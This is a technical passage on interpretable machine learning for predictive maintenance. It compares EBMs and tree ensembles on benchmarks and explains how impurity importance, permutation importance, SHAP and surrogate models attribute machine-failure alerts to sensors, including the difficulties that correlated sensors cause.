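*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which Rudin co-wrote, gives a theoretical reason to expect that a simple model may fit the data about as well as a complex one. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which is called the Rashomon effect. If the set of good models is large, it probably contains a simple one.

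Rudin's second claim is that explanations of black boxes are unreliable. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, she argues, the plant could use the explanation and discard the model. If it agrees with the model only 90% of the time, people cannot tell which tenth is wrong. This is a strong objection to surrogate models, which imitate the original. It applies less well to SHAP values, which add up to the model's output by construction, although they may still not show how the inputs combine. It also matters less where mistakes do little harm. A workshop that accepts dozens of false alarms for each real failure can probably tolerate an explanation that is sometimes wrong.

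She also points out that people often have information the model lacks. A technician may know that a colleague replaced the bearing yesterday. With a readable model, the technician can check whether repairs are among the inputs and discount the alert if they are not.

Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more computation and expert time, that many organisations lack the staff to build them, and that companies earn money by keeping models secret. She proposes two rules. One would ban a black box from certain high-stakes uses if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The other, weaker rule would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

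*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* replies that many real problems are too complicated for interpretable models. It cites an argument from clinical medicine that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best results on average, even if nobody can interpret the model. By the same argument, a fleet operator would have to use whichever model prevents the most breakdowns. Rudin answers that she has not yet found a high-stakes application that needs a black box. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often black boxes are more accurate than interpretable models.

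Another reply is that "interpretable" models may not be understandable to the people who use them. *Research paper published in IJIM*, a notice from the University of Magdeburg (OVGU), summarises a study of how users view different algorithms. The study found that a model's formal interpretability did not guarantee that end users found it explainable. An EBM with twenty curves may suit a reliability engineer but be useless to a technician who has ten minutes to find a fault.

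### Which interpretable model is most accurate

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven GAMs with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. After extensive tuning of all the models, totaling 68,500 runs, they concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability. That conclusion still allows for a small gap on average or a large one on some datasets. They first released the results in September 2024, so the comparison predates the strongest pretrained models.

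Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. They compared nine methods for predicting a number and seven for predicting a yes-or-no class. Four methods, including the EBM, appear in both groups, so their total of 16 includes duplicates. They used 216 non-synthetic datasets, 137 for numbers and 79 for classes. They limited ordinary decision trees to six levels to keep them readable.

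On tasks that predict a number, as RUL estimation does, the EBM had the best average rank. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula, came close, and the difference in scores was not statistically significant. Simple linear models ranked near the bottom. Billa and colleagues could also use a dataset's properties, such as how nonlinear it was, to predict fairly well which of two methods would do better.

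In a harder test, the models trained on three quarters of the range of outcomes and predicted the remaining quarter. This resembles making predictions about machines closer to failure than any in the training data. The EBM and symbolic regression stayed near the top of the ranking, while decision trees dropped.

For classification, the form most alerts take, the EBM had a slight advantage and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did badly. The other methods' results overlapped too much to rank them reliably, and a dataset's properties gave almost no help in choosing among them, so it makes sense to try several. Optimal sparse trees were about as accurate as ordinary trees and much smaller, but they were sensitive to class imbalance, which is a concern for failure data.

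The more elaborate methods also took longer to train, which Billa and colleagues call an "interpretability tax". Optimal sparse trees took about 100 times as long as ordinary trees, and the EBM took 10 to 100 times as long as the simplest methods. The extra time is small in practice, because they allowed at most 300 seconds on one processor core for each final fit. Five minutes, or even several hours of tuning, would matter little at a plant that retrains once a month. An engineer's time spent on features and on checking curves probably costs far more than the computing.

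Billa and colleagues compared interpretable models only with one another. A plant can use their results to decide which interpretable model to try first, but not to measure what it would lose by giving up an ensemble.

### The gap between EBMs and tree ensembles

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) provides a direct comparison on 40 yes-or-no tasks, 24 real and 16 synthetic. Krishnamoorthy tuned every model on one part of the data and tested it on another. The main measure was AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

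| Model | AUC, all 40 tasks | AUC, 24 real tasks | F1, 24 real tasks | Components, all tasks | Tuning time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.917 | 0.909 | 0.780 | 3,415 | 8 |
| XGBoost | 0.917 | 0.908 | 0.771 | 1,708 | 8 |
| EBM | 0.919 | 0.908 | 0.768 | 3,273 | 21 |
| RuleFit | 0.912 | 0.900 | 0.730 | 131 | 126 |

Krishnamoorthy's paper introduces his own method, so he had little reason to favour the EBM over boosting. On average, the EBM lost essentially no AUC. On F1, which depends on the decision threshold, it trailed LightGBM by about one point on the real tasks. RuleFit, which takes rules from a tree ensemble and keeps a short weighted list of them, lost more. The real tasks he describes come from credit, marketing, health and pricing, and none involves machines.

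The components column counts the leaves, table cells or rules an auditor would have to inspect. An EBM has about as many as LightGBM. The EBM is easier to read because its cells form a few curves and tables, but nobody could memorise it or check it by hand in a few minutes. RuleFit's 131 rules are closer to what a team could review in a day.

A broader comparison comes from TabArena, the benchmark on which the pretrained models lead. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, rate models by Elo, a system borrowed from chess. A gap of 400 points means that the stronger model should win on about 91% of datasets. *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on a new pretrained model, gives these ratings as of November 2026:

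| Tuned model | Elo, 38 classification datasets | Elo, 13 regression datasets |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 1,391 | 1,497 |
| LightGBM | 1,375 | 1,451 |
| XGBoost | 1,340 | 1,422 |
| EBM | 1,268 | 1,105 |
| Random forest | 1,151 | 1,130 |

In classification, XGBoost's 72-point lead over the EBM means it should win about 60% of the time. The EBM should beat a random forest about two times in three. Since the random forest is the most common model in the maintenance studies that Arez and colleagues reviewed, many plants could probably switch to an EBM to classify failures without losing accuracy. In regression, XGBoost should beat the EBM about 86% of the time, although this estimate rests on only 13 datasets. An interpretable model therefore probably loses more accuracy on RUL estimates than on alerts, even though the EBM was the best interpretable method that Billa and colleagues tried on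 regression.

These ratings are consistent with Krishnamoorthy's near-tie because Elo reflects how often a model wins, not by how much, and many of the wins may be small. TabPFN-3.5 has an Elo of 1,845 in classification, so it should beat XGBoost on about 95% of such datasets. A plant that keeps XGBoost because it is familiar or takes little compute to run already accepts a larger Elo gap than the one between XGBoost and an EBM.

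Neither benchmark settles the question for machine data. Erickson and colleagues excluded tables unsuited to a random split, which rules out most logs from a small number of machines.

### The overstrain rule

An additive model can fail on a particular dataset for a known reason, and an average over many datasets may not show this. The overstrain rule in the milling table looks like such a case, because its limit on wear times torque changes with the product grade (the limit is 11,000 min·Nm for the low grade).

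Taken alone, the rule is within reach of an additive model. Wear times torque exceeds a limit exactly when the logarithm of wear plus the logarithm of torque exceeds the logarithm of the limit. The model could learn two logarithmic curves and an offset for each grade. The trouble is that the same curves must also serve the other failure rules. The following four operations all use the low grade and an air temperature of 300 K:

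| Operation | Tool wear (min) | Torque (Nm) | Speed (rpm) | Process temperature (K) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 190 | 60 | 1,400 | 310 | Overstrain failure |
| B | 50 | 45 | 1,350 | 308 | Heat failure |
| C | 190 | 45 | 1,350 | 310 | No failure |
| D | 50 | 60 | 1,400 | 308 | No failure |

A and B together contain the same values as C and D, so whatever curves the model learns, the scores of A and B must add up to the same total as the scores of C and D. No threshold can therefore separate the two failures from the two healthy operations. A tree can separate them because it can test wear only on the branch where torque is high.

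An EBM can address this by adding a table for wear and torque. But the table is the same for every grade, so the model has to handle the changing limit by shifting the whole score up or down, which also affects its response to the other rules. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) states more generally that additive models lose accuracy on data dominated by interactions among many inputs.

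The EBM may also miss the right pair. As Krishnamoorthy explains, it ranks pairs by the error left after fitting the single curves, and can give low priority to a pair of inputs that are uninformative on their own. That is unlikely here, because torque by itself has the strongest link to failure of any input in the table.

An engineer can remove most of the difficulty by adding one column, wear times torque. Its values for operations A, B, C and D are 11,400, 2,250, 8,550 and 3,000. An additive model can then give two points for a product above 11,000, one point for a speed below 1,380 rpm and one point for a process temperature below 308.6 K. A and B score two points, and C and D score one. With this column, even logistic regression can express the overstrain rule exactly, using one weight for the product and an offset for each grade. Some errors may remain near the limits for the higher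 grades, where the model adds the offsets to points from the other rules.

Krishnamoorthy's synthetic tests show a similar effect on a larger scale. In one, he hid two interacting pairs among 100 inputs. A version of his method that looks for such pairs and adds columns like their product reached an AUC of 0.960, compared with 0.956 for the EBM and only 0.881 for XGBoost, so ensembles can miss interactions too. But the added column must have the right form. On a task based on modular arithmetic, in which the outcome follows a repeating pattern, the same version scored only 0.710, while another that did not rely on such columns scored 0.997. To choose the right column for a real machine, an engineer has to know or suspect the physics behind the failure.

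### A procedure for choosing

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models, moving through GAMs to more complex ones, and measuring the gain at each step. For a maintenance team, this means training logistic regression, an EBM and a boosted ensemble on the same features and the same data split, made by machine or by date depending on the intended use. Each model should get similar tuning effort, because a carefully tuned ensemble will usually beat an EBM left on its default settings.

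The team should then set each model's threshold from the plant's own costs and compare the models' missed failures and false alarms on the test data. AUC is not enough because it averages over all thresholds, including ones no planner would choose.

A small test set gives only a rough estimate of recall. In Su and Tseng's milling test, the random forest caught 57 of 68 failures, so its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 91%. When comparing two models, it helps to look only at the failures that one caught and the other missed. If the ensemble alone caught four and the EBM alone caught two, chance could easily explain the difference, and the team should keep the EBM.

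If the ensemble is clearly better, the next step is to examine the failures that only it caught. They may share a pattern, such as high wear combined with high torque, that an engineer can turn into a new column for the readable model. Rudin accepts the use of black boxes to find out what level of accuracy is possible. The team can repeat the comparison on validation data after adding each column.

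The plant has to weigh any remaining gap against the cost of a failure. Two extra missed failures a year may be acceptable for a pump with a spare beside it, but not for the Porto trains' air unit, which has no backup. In the second case, the plant should use the ensemble, explain it, and keep the EBM's results on record. A plant that buys its system from a supplier can ask for the same comparison in the contract, which would be a private version of Rudin's weaker rule.

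## Measuring which sensors the model relies on

Engineers can't read the reasons for an alert directly from an ensemble, but they can measure how much the model depends on each sensor. The usual measures are impurity importance, permutation importance and SHAP values, which can rank the same sensors in different orders.

A small model that copies the milling table's heat rule shows why. It issues an alert only if the temperature difference between process and air and the speed are both low. Suppose the difference is low in 20% of operations and the speed in 10%, independently of each other, and that the model is always right. These percentages are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The model then issues an alert in 2% of operations.

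### Impurity importance

Impurity importance takes almost no extra computation, because the training program already has the numbers required. For each split in a tree, the program weights the reduction in Gini impurity by the share of rows that reach the split. It then adds up the weighted reductions for each input and averages the totals over all the trees. Gradient-boosting programs compute a similar total, called gain, from the reduction in training error.

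In the small model, the impurity before any cut is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0392. A first cut on speed would reduce it by 0.0072 and a first cut on temperature by 0.0032, so the algorithm starts with speed. The temperature cut below it then removes the remaining 0.0320. Temperature therefore gets 82% of the importance and speed 18%, although an alert needs both. If the tree had started with temperature, temperature would have got 8% and speed 92%, so the measure gives more importance to whichever input the tree uses last.

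This bias can make an input look less important just when the model relies on it more. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives the example of a tree that outputs 80 if a patient has both fever and cough, and 0 otherwise. In a second version, a cough always adds 10 to the output. The second tree depends more on cough, so it splits on cough first, and the importance of cough, measured as the reduction in variance, drops from 800 to 625. In a random forest, different trees start with different inputs, which evens out some of the bias.

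Impurity importance also favours inputs with many distinct values, because they offer more places to cut. *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)*, from the Python library scikit-learn, added two columns of random values to a table of Titanic passengers and trained a forest to predict who survived. The forest classified every training row correctly but only 81% of the test rows. Impurity importance ranked the random column of continuous numbers among the most important inputs, well above the random column with three categories.

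Maintenance tables can contain such columns. The milling data include a row identifier that runs from 1 to 10,000, which could rank high if an engineer forgets to remove it. The product grade has only three values and could rank too low, although it sets the overstrain limit. Maintenance researchers still use the measure. Cummins and colleagues describe a ship propulsion study that used it to explain its random forests.

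### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much worse a trained model performs when one sensor's readings no longer belong to the right rows:

1. Score the model on test data, for example by its recall.
2. Shuffle one column, so that each row gets the reading of some other row, and leave the other columns alone.
3. Score the model again, without retraining it.
4. Repeat the shuffle several times, and subtract the average score from the original one.

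As a formula, the importance of input *j* is

$$i_j = s - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_{k,j}$$

where *s* is the original score, *K* is the number of shuffles and *s* with two indices is the score after shuffle *k* of column *j*.

When the temperature column is shuffled, the small model misses four in five real failures (1.6% of all rows) and raises false alarms on another 1.6% of rows. Accuracy falls only from 100% to 96.8%, but recall falls from 100% to 20%. Shuffling the speed column reduces accuracy to 96.4% and recall to 10%. *Permutation feature importance*, from scikit-learn, warns that the choice of score can be critical when one class is rare, as failures are. A maintenance team should use recall at its chosen threshold or, better, the cost of the errors.

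Permutation importance gives the random Titanic columns an importance close to zero, as long as the shuffling uses test data. On the training data they still look useful because the forest memorised them. The method also has a serious weakness when sensors are correlated.

### Dividing the credit for one alert

SHAP values explain individual alerts, which neither of these measures does. They use a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its players. Here the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction.

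The rule reveals the inputs one at a time and records how much the expected output changes at each step. The result depends on the order, so the rule averages over all possible orders. The credit for input *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} w(S)\,\bigl[v(S \text{ and } i) - v(S)\bigr] \qquad \text{with} \qquad w(S) = \frac{n!\,(M-n-1)!}{M!}$$

Here *M* is the number of inputs, *S* is any group of inputs without *i* (including the empty group), *n* is the number of inputs in *S*, and *v* is the expected output when only the inputs in the group are known. The weight *w* is the share of orderings of the *M* inputs in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

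Take an operation with a low temperature difference and a low speed, so the output is 1. Before anything is known, the expected output is 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02, the baseline. Once the low temperature difference is known, the chance of an alert is 0.10, because only the speed is still in doubt. If the low speed comes first, the chance is 0.20. There are two orders:

| Order | Credit to temperature difference | Credit to speed |
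|---|---|---|
| Temperature first | 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08 | 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 |
| Speed first | 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 | 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18 |
| Average | 0.44 | 0.54 |

The credits add up to 0.98, and adding the baseline of 0.02 gives the output of 1.

Speed gets more credit only because low speeds are rarer in this example. Either raising the speed or widening the temperature difference would cancel the alert, so a technician cannot use the larger credit to decide where to start. The two credits also do not show that the conditions had to occur together. SHAP interaction values, an extension of the method, separate out this joint effect. They attribute 0.72 of the 0.98 to the combination, 0.08 to the temperature alone and 0.18 to the speed alone.

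Lundberg and colleagues give a mathematical argument for this rule: it is the only way of dividing the credit additively that has three properties. The credits add up to the model's output, a missing input gets no credit, and an input's credit never falls when a change to the model makes the input matter more. Impurity importance lacks the last property.

They also asked 34 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to divide the credit in the fever-and-cough example, and the most common answer was the equal split that SHAP gives. But the two symptoms play identical roles in that version of the tree, so most rules would look fair there. The result is little evidence of whether people would understand a split of 0.44 and 0.54.

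### From single alerts to a ranking

To rank the sensors for the whole model, engineers compute the SHAP values for many rows, drop the minus signs and take the average for each input. Without that step, positive and negative credits would cancel out. The small model has four kinds of operation:

| Temperature difference | Speed | Share of rows | Credit to temperature | Credit to speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
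| Low | Low | 2% | +0.44 | +0.54 |
| Low | Normal | 18% | +0.04 | −0.06 |
| Normal | Low | 8% | −0.11 | +0.09 |
| Normal | Normal | 72% | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The mean absolute SHAP value is 0.032 for temperature and 0.036 for speed. Shuffling each column lowers accuracy by the same amounts. The two measures match because the model is simple and the inputs are independent. Impurity importance, however, put temperature far ahead of speed.

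Averaging a sensor's effect over all predictions hides rare, large effects. If one sensor shifts every prediction by 0.01 and another shifts 1% of predictions by 0.5, their averages are 0.01 and 0.005, so the sensor behind the serious alerts ranks second. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, found this pattern in a model of the risk of death, where some medical tests with a low overall ranking mattered greatly for a few people. They recommend a plot with one dot per person instead of one bar per input. Because failures are rare, a maintenance team should at least compute a separate average over the alerts.

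Mean absolute SHAP also measures how far an input moves the predictions, not whether it makes them more accurate, so a sensor whose noise the model has memorised can score highly. In the same paper, the researchers avoid this by dividing up the model's error instead of its output. They tested the method on a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take. When they swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data, the overall error did not reveal the problem, but the part of the error attributed to one of the rooms changed clearly at that point. A plant could use the same check to detect when someone has reconnected two sensors the wrong way round.

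A ranking also reflects any mistakes in the model behind it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Milling Machine Predictive Maintenance Based on Machine Learning and SHAP*, conclude from a SHAP chart that process temperature has the most influence on milling failures and that higher temperatures raise the risk. But under the heat rule, a warmer process makes a heat failure less likely at a given air temperature.

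Their best model has a mean squared error of 0.896 and an R² of 0.774, which implies that the quantity it predicts has a variance of about 4. A yes-or-no failure label cannot have a variance above 0.25, but the air temperature has a standard deviation of 2 K and so a variance of 4. Its correlation with the process temperature is 0.88, which gives 0.774 when squared, the same as the model's R². The model therefore very probably predicts the air temperature, and the chart has little to do with failures.

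### How TreeSHAP works and what it costs

The Shapley formula covers every possible group of inputs. Twelve inputs form 4,096 groups, and 100 inputs form about 10³⁰. TreeSHAP, an algorithm Lundberg, Erion and Lee introduced in 2018, computes exact Shapley values for tree-based models without working through the groups one by one.

The algorithm has to compute a tree's output when an input is unknown. At a cut on a known input, it follows the branch that matches the reading. At a cut on an unknown input, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that took it. In the small model, suppose the temperature difference is known to be low and the speed is unknown. The slow branch has a weight of 0.1 and leads to an alert, and the other branch has a weight of 0.9 and does not, so the expected output is 0.10.

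The algorithm saves computation by handling all the groups in one pass. As it moves down a tree, it tracks the proportion of groups that would reach each node, separately for each group size because the weights in the formula depend on size. It then adds up the credits from all the trees, which is valid because the ensemble's output is the sum of the trees' outputs.

The work needed to explain one prediction grows with *TLD*², where *T* is the number of trees, *L* the number of leaves per tree and *D* the depth. For Su and Tseng's 200 trees, each with up to 64 leaves and six levels, this is at most about 460,000 steps. The direct method would take about 52 million steps for their twelve inputs. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 in 0.08 seconds. Black-box methods, which sample the model's outputs, would have needed almost two days of processor time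 to explain their kidney-disease dataset.

Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, found a faster way to do the sum. Suppose that each of the other inputs is known with probability *p*. In the small model, revealing the temperature adds 0.80 if the speed is known and 0.08 if it is not, so on average it adds 0.08 + 0.72*p*. Averaging this over all values of *p* from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley credit:

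$$\int_0^1 (0.08 + 0.72p)\,dp = 0.44$$

For a real ensemble, eight well-chosen values of *p* are enough to compute the integral to machine precision. On 12 test models, the new method was between 1.06 and 10.6 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor. TreeSHAP also accumulated rounding errors in trees deeper than 32 levels, while the new method did not. XGBoost (2026) adopted the new method in version 3.3.0, released in June. The gain hardly matters for small models, since TreeSHAP already explained 1,000 rows in a few milliseconds.

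Both algorithms compute path-dependent SHAP, so called because the weights for unknown inputs come from the paths in the tree. Background SHAP instead fills in an unknown input with values from a set of reference rows, such as a month of healthy running. This used to be slow, because a program had to compare every row it explained with every reference row. Newer algorithms avoid this but need a preparatory step that grows quickly with tree depth. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) reduced the growth from a factor of 3 per level to a factor of 2, which makes trees of up to 21 levels practical.

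*From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025), which introduced the algorithm they improved, reports explaining 3 million rows against 5 million reference rows in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 44 minutes for the best earlier method. A plant that explains a few dozen alerts a day can ignore the computing time of either kind and choose between them based on how they treat correlated sensors.

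### Why boosting credits come in log-odds

A random forest averages its trees' probabilities, so its SHAP values are shares of a probability, as in the small model. A boosted classifier adds up its trees' outputs to get a score in log-odds, so TreeSHAP usually explains that score.

A technician cannot read these credits as percentages. A credit of +2 multiplies the odds of failure by about 7.4, whatever the starting point. If the other inputs put the risk at 2%, this raises it by 11 percentage points, to 13%, but if they put it at 50%, it rises by 38 points, to 88%.

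Log-odds do have an advantage for maintenance models trained on artificially balanced data. Balancing inflates the score, and adding a constant corrects this, about −3.3 when 3.4% of operations fail. The constant changes the baseline but not the credits, so the explanation is valid even without the correction, although the uncorrected probability is far too high.

Explaining the probability directly, which background SHAP allows, makes the numbers easier to read. Another option is to convert only the baseline and the final output to probabilities and rank the inputs by importance without showing numbers. Meas, Machlev and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability and Transparency of Classifiers for Air-Handling Unit Faults*, judged the raw values too hard for heating and ventilation engineers to understand and rescaled them into percentages with a logistic curve. Because the curve isn't straight,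 credits converted one at a time generally no longer add up to the model's output.

Estimates of remaining useful life avoid this problem because their credits are in cycles or days. *An Explainable Regression Framework for Predicting Remaining Useful Life of Machines* (Khan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) explains an estimate of 148 cycles for an engine that had 151 left. It starts from the average estimate and shows which sensors raised or lowered it. A credit of −10 would mean that a sensor lowered the estimate by ten cycles. A negative credit in these models is a sign of trouble, whereas in models that raise alerts a positive credit is, so a plant that uses both needs to label them clearly.

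### Two gauges on one pipe

Sensors on the same machine often provide nearly the same information. In the milling data, air and process temperature have a correlation of 0.88 because the simulation generates process temperature from air temperature, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository. Speed and torque have a correlation of −0.88 because the simulation calculates speed from a fixed power.

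Suppose two pressure gauges on one pipe always agree, and a forest uses each in half of its trees. Each gauge then gets half of pressure's impurity importance and half of its SHAP credit. If the total is 0.40 for pressure and 0.30 for temperature, the chart will show temperature first at 0.30 and each gauge at 0.20.

Boosting may split the credit less evenly. Once the trees have used one gauge, the other adds nothing, so small differences in noise can determine which gauge gets most of the credit. If so, retraining next month could move the credit from one to the other even if the machine hasn't changed.

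Shuffling one gauge at a time understates how much a model relies on gauges that duplicate each other. Suppose a model estimates remaining life from the average of two such gauges. When one is shuffled, the other still gives the right reading, so the error in the average is half what it would be with a single gauge. The squared error is then a quarter as large, and each gauge appears to matter a quarter as much as a single gauge would. With ten gauges, each would appear to matter 1% as much.

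Counting the alerts that change when a sensor is shuffled can completely miss a model's reliance on pressure. If a forest divides its trees equally among three identical pressure gauges and issues an alert when more than half of the trees vote for one, shuffling any single gauge changes no alerts. All three gauges get an importance of zero, although the model uses no other sensors.

Something similar happens on real data in scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*. A random forest classifies a breast-cancer dataset with 97% accuracy, yet shuffling any one column reduces accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points, which would wrongly suggest that none of the columns matter.

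Shuffling can also overstate a sensor's importance, because it creates combinations of readings that never occur. The process in the milling data is about 10 K warmer than the air, give or take 1 K, so the difference falls below the 8.6 K limit in roughly 8% of operations. Shuffling the process temperature pairs it with the air temperature from a different operation, which raises that share to about 32%, assuming bell-shaped distributions. The model could then raise a false heat alarm for any slow operation that shuffling moved below the limit, which inflates the measured importance of the process temperature.

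*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) traces the effect in random forests to regions with no training data, where the model must extrapolate, and finds that an irrelevant input can look important as a result. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) proves for linear models that collecting more test data doesn't remove the error if the training set stays the same. Correlation can therefore raise or lower permutation importance, and the chart alone doesn't show which has happened.

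*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two versions of SHAP, path-dependent and background, give different credits whenever inputs are correlated. Consider a tree that issues an alert only if two gauges both read high, testing gauge A first and then gauge B. In the training data, both gauges read high in 10% of rows, and neither reads high alone. Every training row that passes the cut on A also passes the cut on B, so path-dependent SHAP gives A all 0.90 of the credit for an alert and B none. If the tree tests B first, B gets all the credit, although the two trees give the same output for every possible reading.

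Background SHAP gives each gauge 0.45 in both cases, because it uses only the model's outputs and ignores the layout of the tree. To compute these values, it has to evaluate the tree with one gauge high and the other low, a combination that occurs only when a gauge has failed. The equal split is probably the better answer for a technician, since it doesn't depend on which layout training happened to produce.

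### Grouping sensors, or shuffling within limits

The simplest remedy is to treat correlated sensors as one. The scikit-learn developers grouped the columns of the breast-cancer table by their rank correlation, kept one column from each group and retrained the forest. Accuracy stayed at 97%, and the shuffled scores became meaningful. They chose the grouping cut-off by eye, but a reliability engineer has better information and can group the sensors by the pipe, bearing or motor they monitor.

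Removing one of the two gauges from the model has a drawback, because the second gauge is useful when the first one fails. An engineer can instead keep both and measure their importance as a group. For permutation importance, the engineer shuffles the two columns together, so that each row gets both readings from the same other row. For SHAP, the engineer adds the two gauges' credits, which gives the 0.40 for pressure in the example above.

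Computed features make the grouping harder. Su and Tseng's product of wear and torque, for example, belongs to two sensors. In the dairy study, *On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance*, the label depends only on the combined strength of the vibration, but SHAP divided the credit among several vibration columns with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Grouping these columns as "vibration" would have made the credits match the labelling rule.

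The other remedy is conditional permutation, which shuffles gauge A only among rows where gauge B has about the same reading. This avoids most of the impossible combinations. *TRIP* (2025) provides a statistical test for when conditional permutation is necessary. In its simulations, two correlated inputs scored much higher under ordinary shuffling than under conditional shuffling, while independent inputs scored about the same under both.

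Conditional scores also have drawbacks. If two gauges nearly agree, shuffling one among rows where the other is the same changes almost nothing, so both score close to zero. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) explains that the conditional score estimates how much accuracy would fall if the sensor were removed and the model retrained. When a sensor is correlated with many others, few rows match on all of them, so the program has to accept looser matches that bring back some of the impossible combinations. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) adds that the change alters what the score means and in the worst case breaks the method.

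The conditional score is right for a manager deciding whether a gauge is worth replacing, because it shows what the plant would lose without it. It can mislead a technician looking for a fault, since a pressure problem may appear on two gauges that both have a conditional score of zero. The group score suits the technician better.

### Two ensembles explained on the same faults

If the credit each sensor receives partly reflects accidents of training, two ensembles trained on the same data may explain the same fault differently. In 2022, Meas and colleagues compared a random forest and an XGBoost model using data from one air-handling unit, the machine that heats, cools and circulates the air, in an Estonian shopping mall. They trained both models to recognise five kinds of fault labelled by an engineer, then used SHAP to rank each model's inputs for two of the faults.

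When the heat recovery had stopped working, the two models had the same five most important inputs, and both ranked heat-recovery efficiency first. When the heating valve leaked, they shared three of the five, including the top two. XGBoost relied more on the gap between the supply air temperature and its target, while the forest relied more on heat-recovery efficiency. That efficiency is probably correlated with heat-recovery speed, which both models ranked second.

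This is fairly good agreement, but the test was easy. Heat-recovery efficiency almost defines the first fault. Both models were nearly perfect on the test data. The researchers had chosen those data at random from readings taken every 15 minutes, so many test rows had near-copies in the training set. The XGBoost model had only ten trees. Meas and colleagues say the comparison cannot settle which model is better, partly because the explanations may not fully represent the models.

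A more recent comparison, from injection moulding, shows somewhat less agreement. *Enhancing the Product Quality of the Injection Process Using eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the inputs that make up 70% of the total mean absolute SHAP value, seven for XGBoost and six for LightGBM. The two lists share four inputs, including the maximum injection pressure, which ranks first in both. Several of the others look like stand-ins for one another. For example, XGBoost's list has the temperature of barrel zone 1 where LightGBM's has that of zone 3.

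An engineer may disagree with an explanation even when two models agree. In one case from Meas and colleagues, a fan's pressure sensor failed and its reading dropped from 44.5 to 3.6 pascals. The controller uses the pressure to set the fan speed, so the speed fell from 75% to 30%. In the explanation of the XGBoost alert, fan speed accounted for 68% and pressure for 13%. One of the seven engineers who reviewed the explanations objected that pressure should count for more.

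The model could recognise the fault from either reading, but a technician who followed the larger credit would have inspected a healthy fan. Adding the two credits gives 81% for the fan and its pressure sensor as a unit, and a hand-held gauge would then show which of the two had failed.

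## Approximating the ensemble with simpler models, rules and counterfactuals

SHAP values show how much each sensor contributed to an alert, but not which readings would have prevented it. To find that out, an engineer can train a small model to imitate the ensemble, extract if–then rules from its trees, or search for a change in the readings that would cancel the alert. A simplified explanation can misrepresent the ensemble, and even an exact one can suggest a change that nobody can make.

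### A small tree trained on the ensemble's outputs

A surrogate model is a simple model trained to imitate a complex one. A global surrogate imitates it over the whole range of operation. To build one, an engineer would:

1. Run the ensemble on a large set of rows and record its outputs.
2. Train a small decision tree to predict those outputs instead of the real failures.
3. Run both models on new rows and measure how closely they agree.

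A surrogate of this kind produces the rules that accompany each alarm on the Porto trains. The rows in step 1 need no failure labels, so the engineer can use months of ordinary readings.

The agreement in step 3 is called fidelity. It measures how closely the surrogate matches the model's predictions, not how accurately it predicts machine failures. A surrogate with perfect fidelity to Su and Tseng's XGBoost model would reproduce its 74 false alarms along with its 58 correct alerts.

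Measuring fidelity as the share of rows on which the surrogate and the ensemble agree is misleading for the same reason that accuracy is. XGBoost raised 132 alerts on the 2,000 milling test rows. A surrogate that never issues an alert agrees with it on the other 1,868 rows, so its fidelity is 93.4%. Against the random forest, which raised 90 alerts, the same surrogate scores 95.5%.

Fidelity therefore has to be measured on the alerts. Suppose a small tree issues 120 alerts, of which 100 match XGBoost's (invented figures, for illustration):

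| Surrogate | Agreement on all rows | XGBoost alerts reproduced | Surrogate alerts that match | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never issues an alert | 93.4% | 0% | none issued | 0 |
| Small tree | 97.4% | 76% | 83% | 0.61 |

The tree has no explanation for 32 of the 132 alerts, despite its high score of 97.4%. A technician who looked up one of those alerts would reach a branch that predicts normal running.

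The last column adapts a measure from Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, which compares the surrogate with a trivial reference:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{D(\text{surrogate})}{D(\text{reference})}$$

*D* is the average squared difference from the ensemble's output. For yes-or-no outputs, it equals the share of rows on which a model disagrees with the ensemble. That share is 2.6% for the tree and 6.6% for the reference that never issues an alert. A skill of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means the surrogate matches the ensemble less closely than the reference does.

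The engineer also has to choose whether to train the surrogate on the ensemble's alerts or its scores. Scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become alerts at a threshold of 0.5, so a surrogate trained on alerts cannot explain why one is more urgent than the other.

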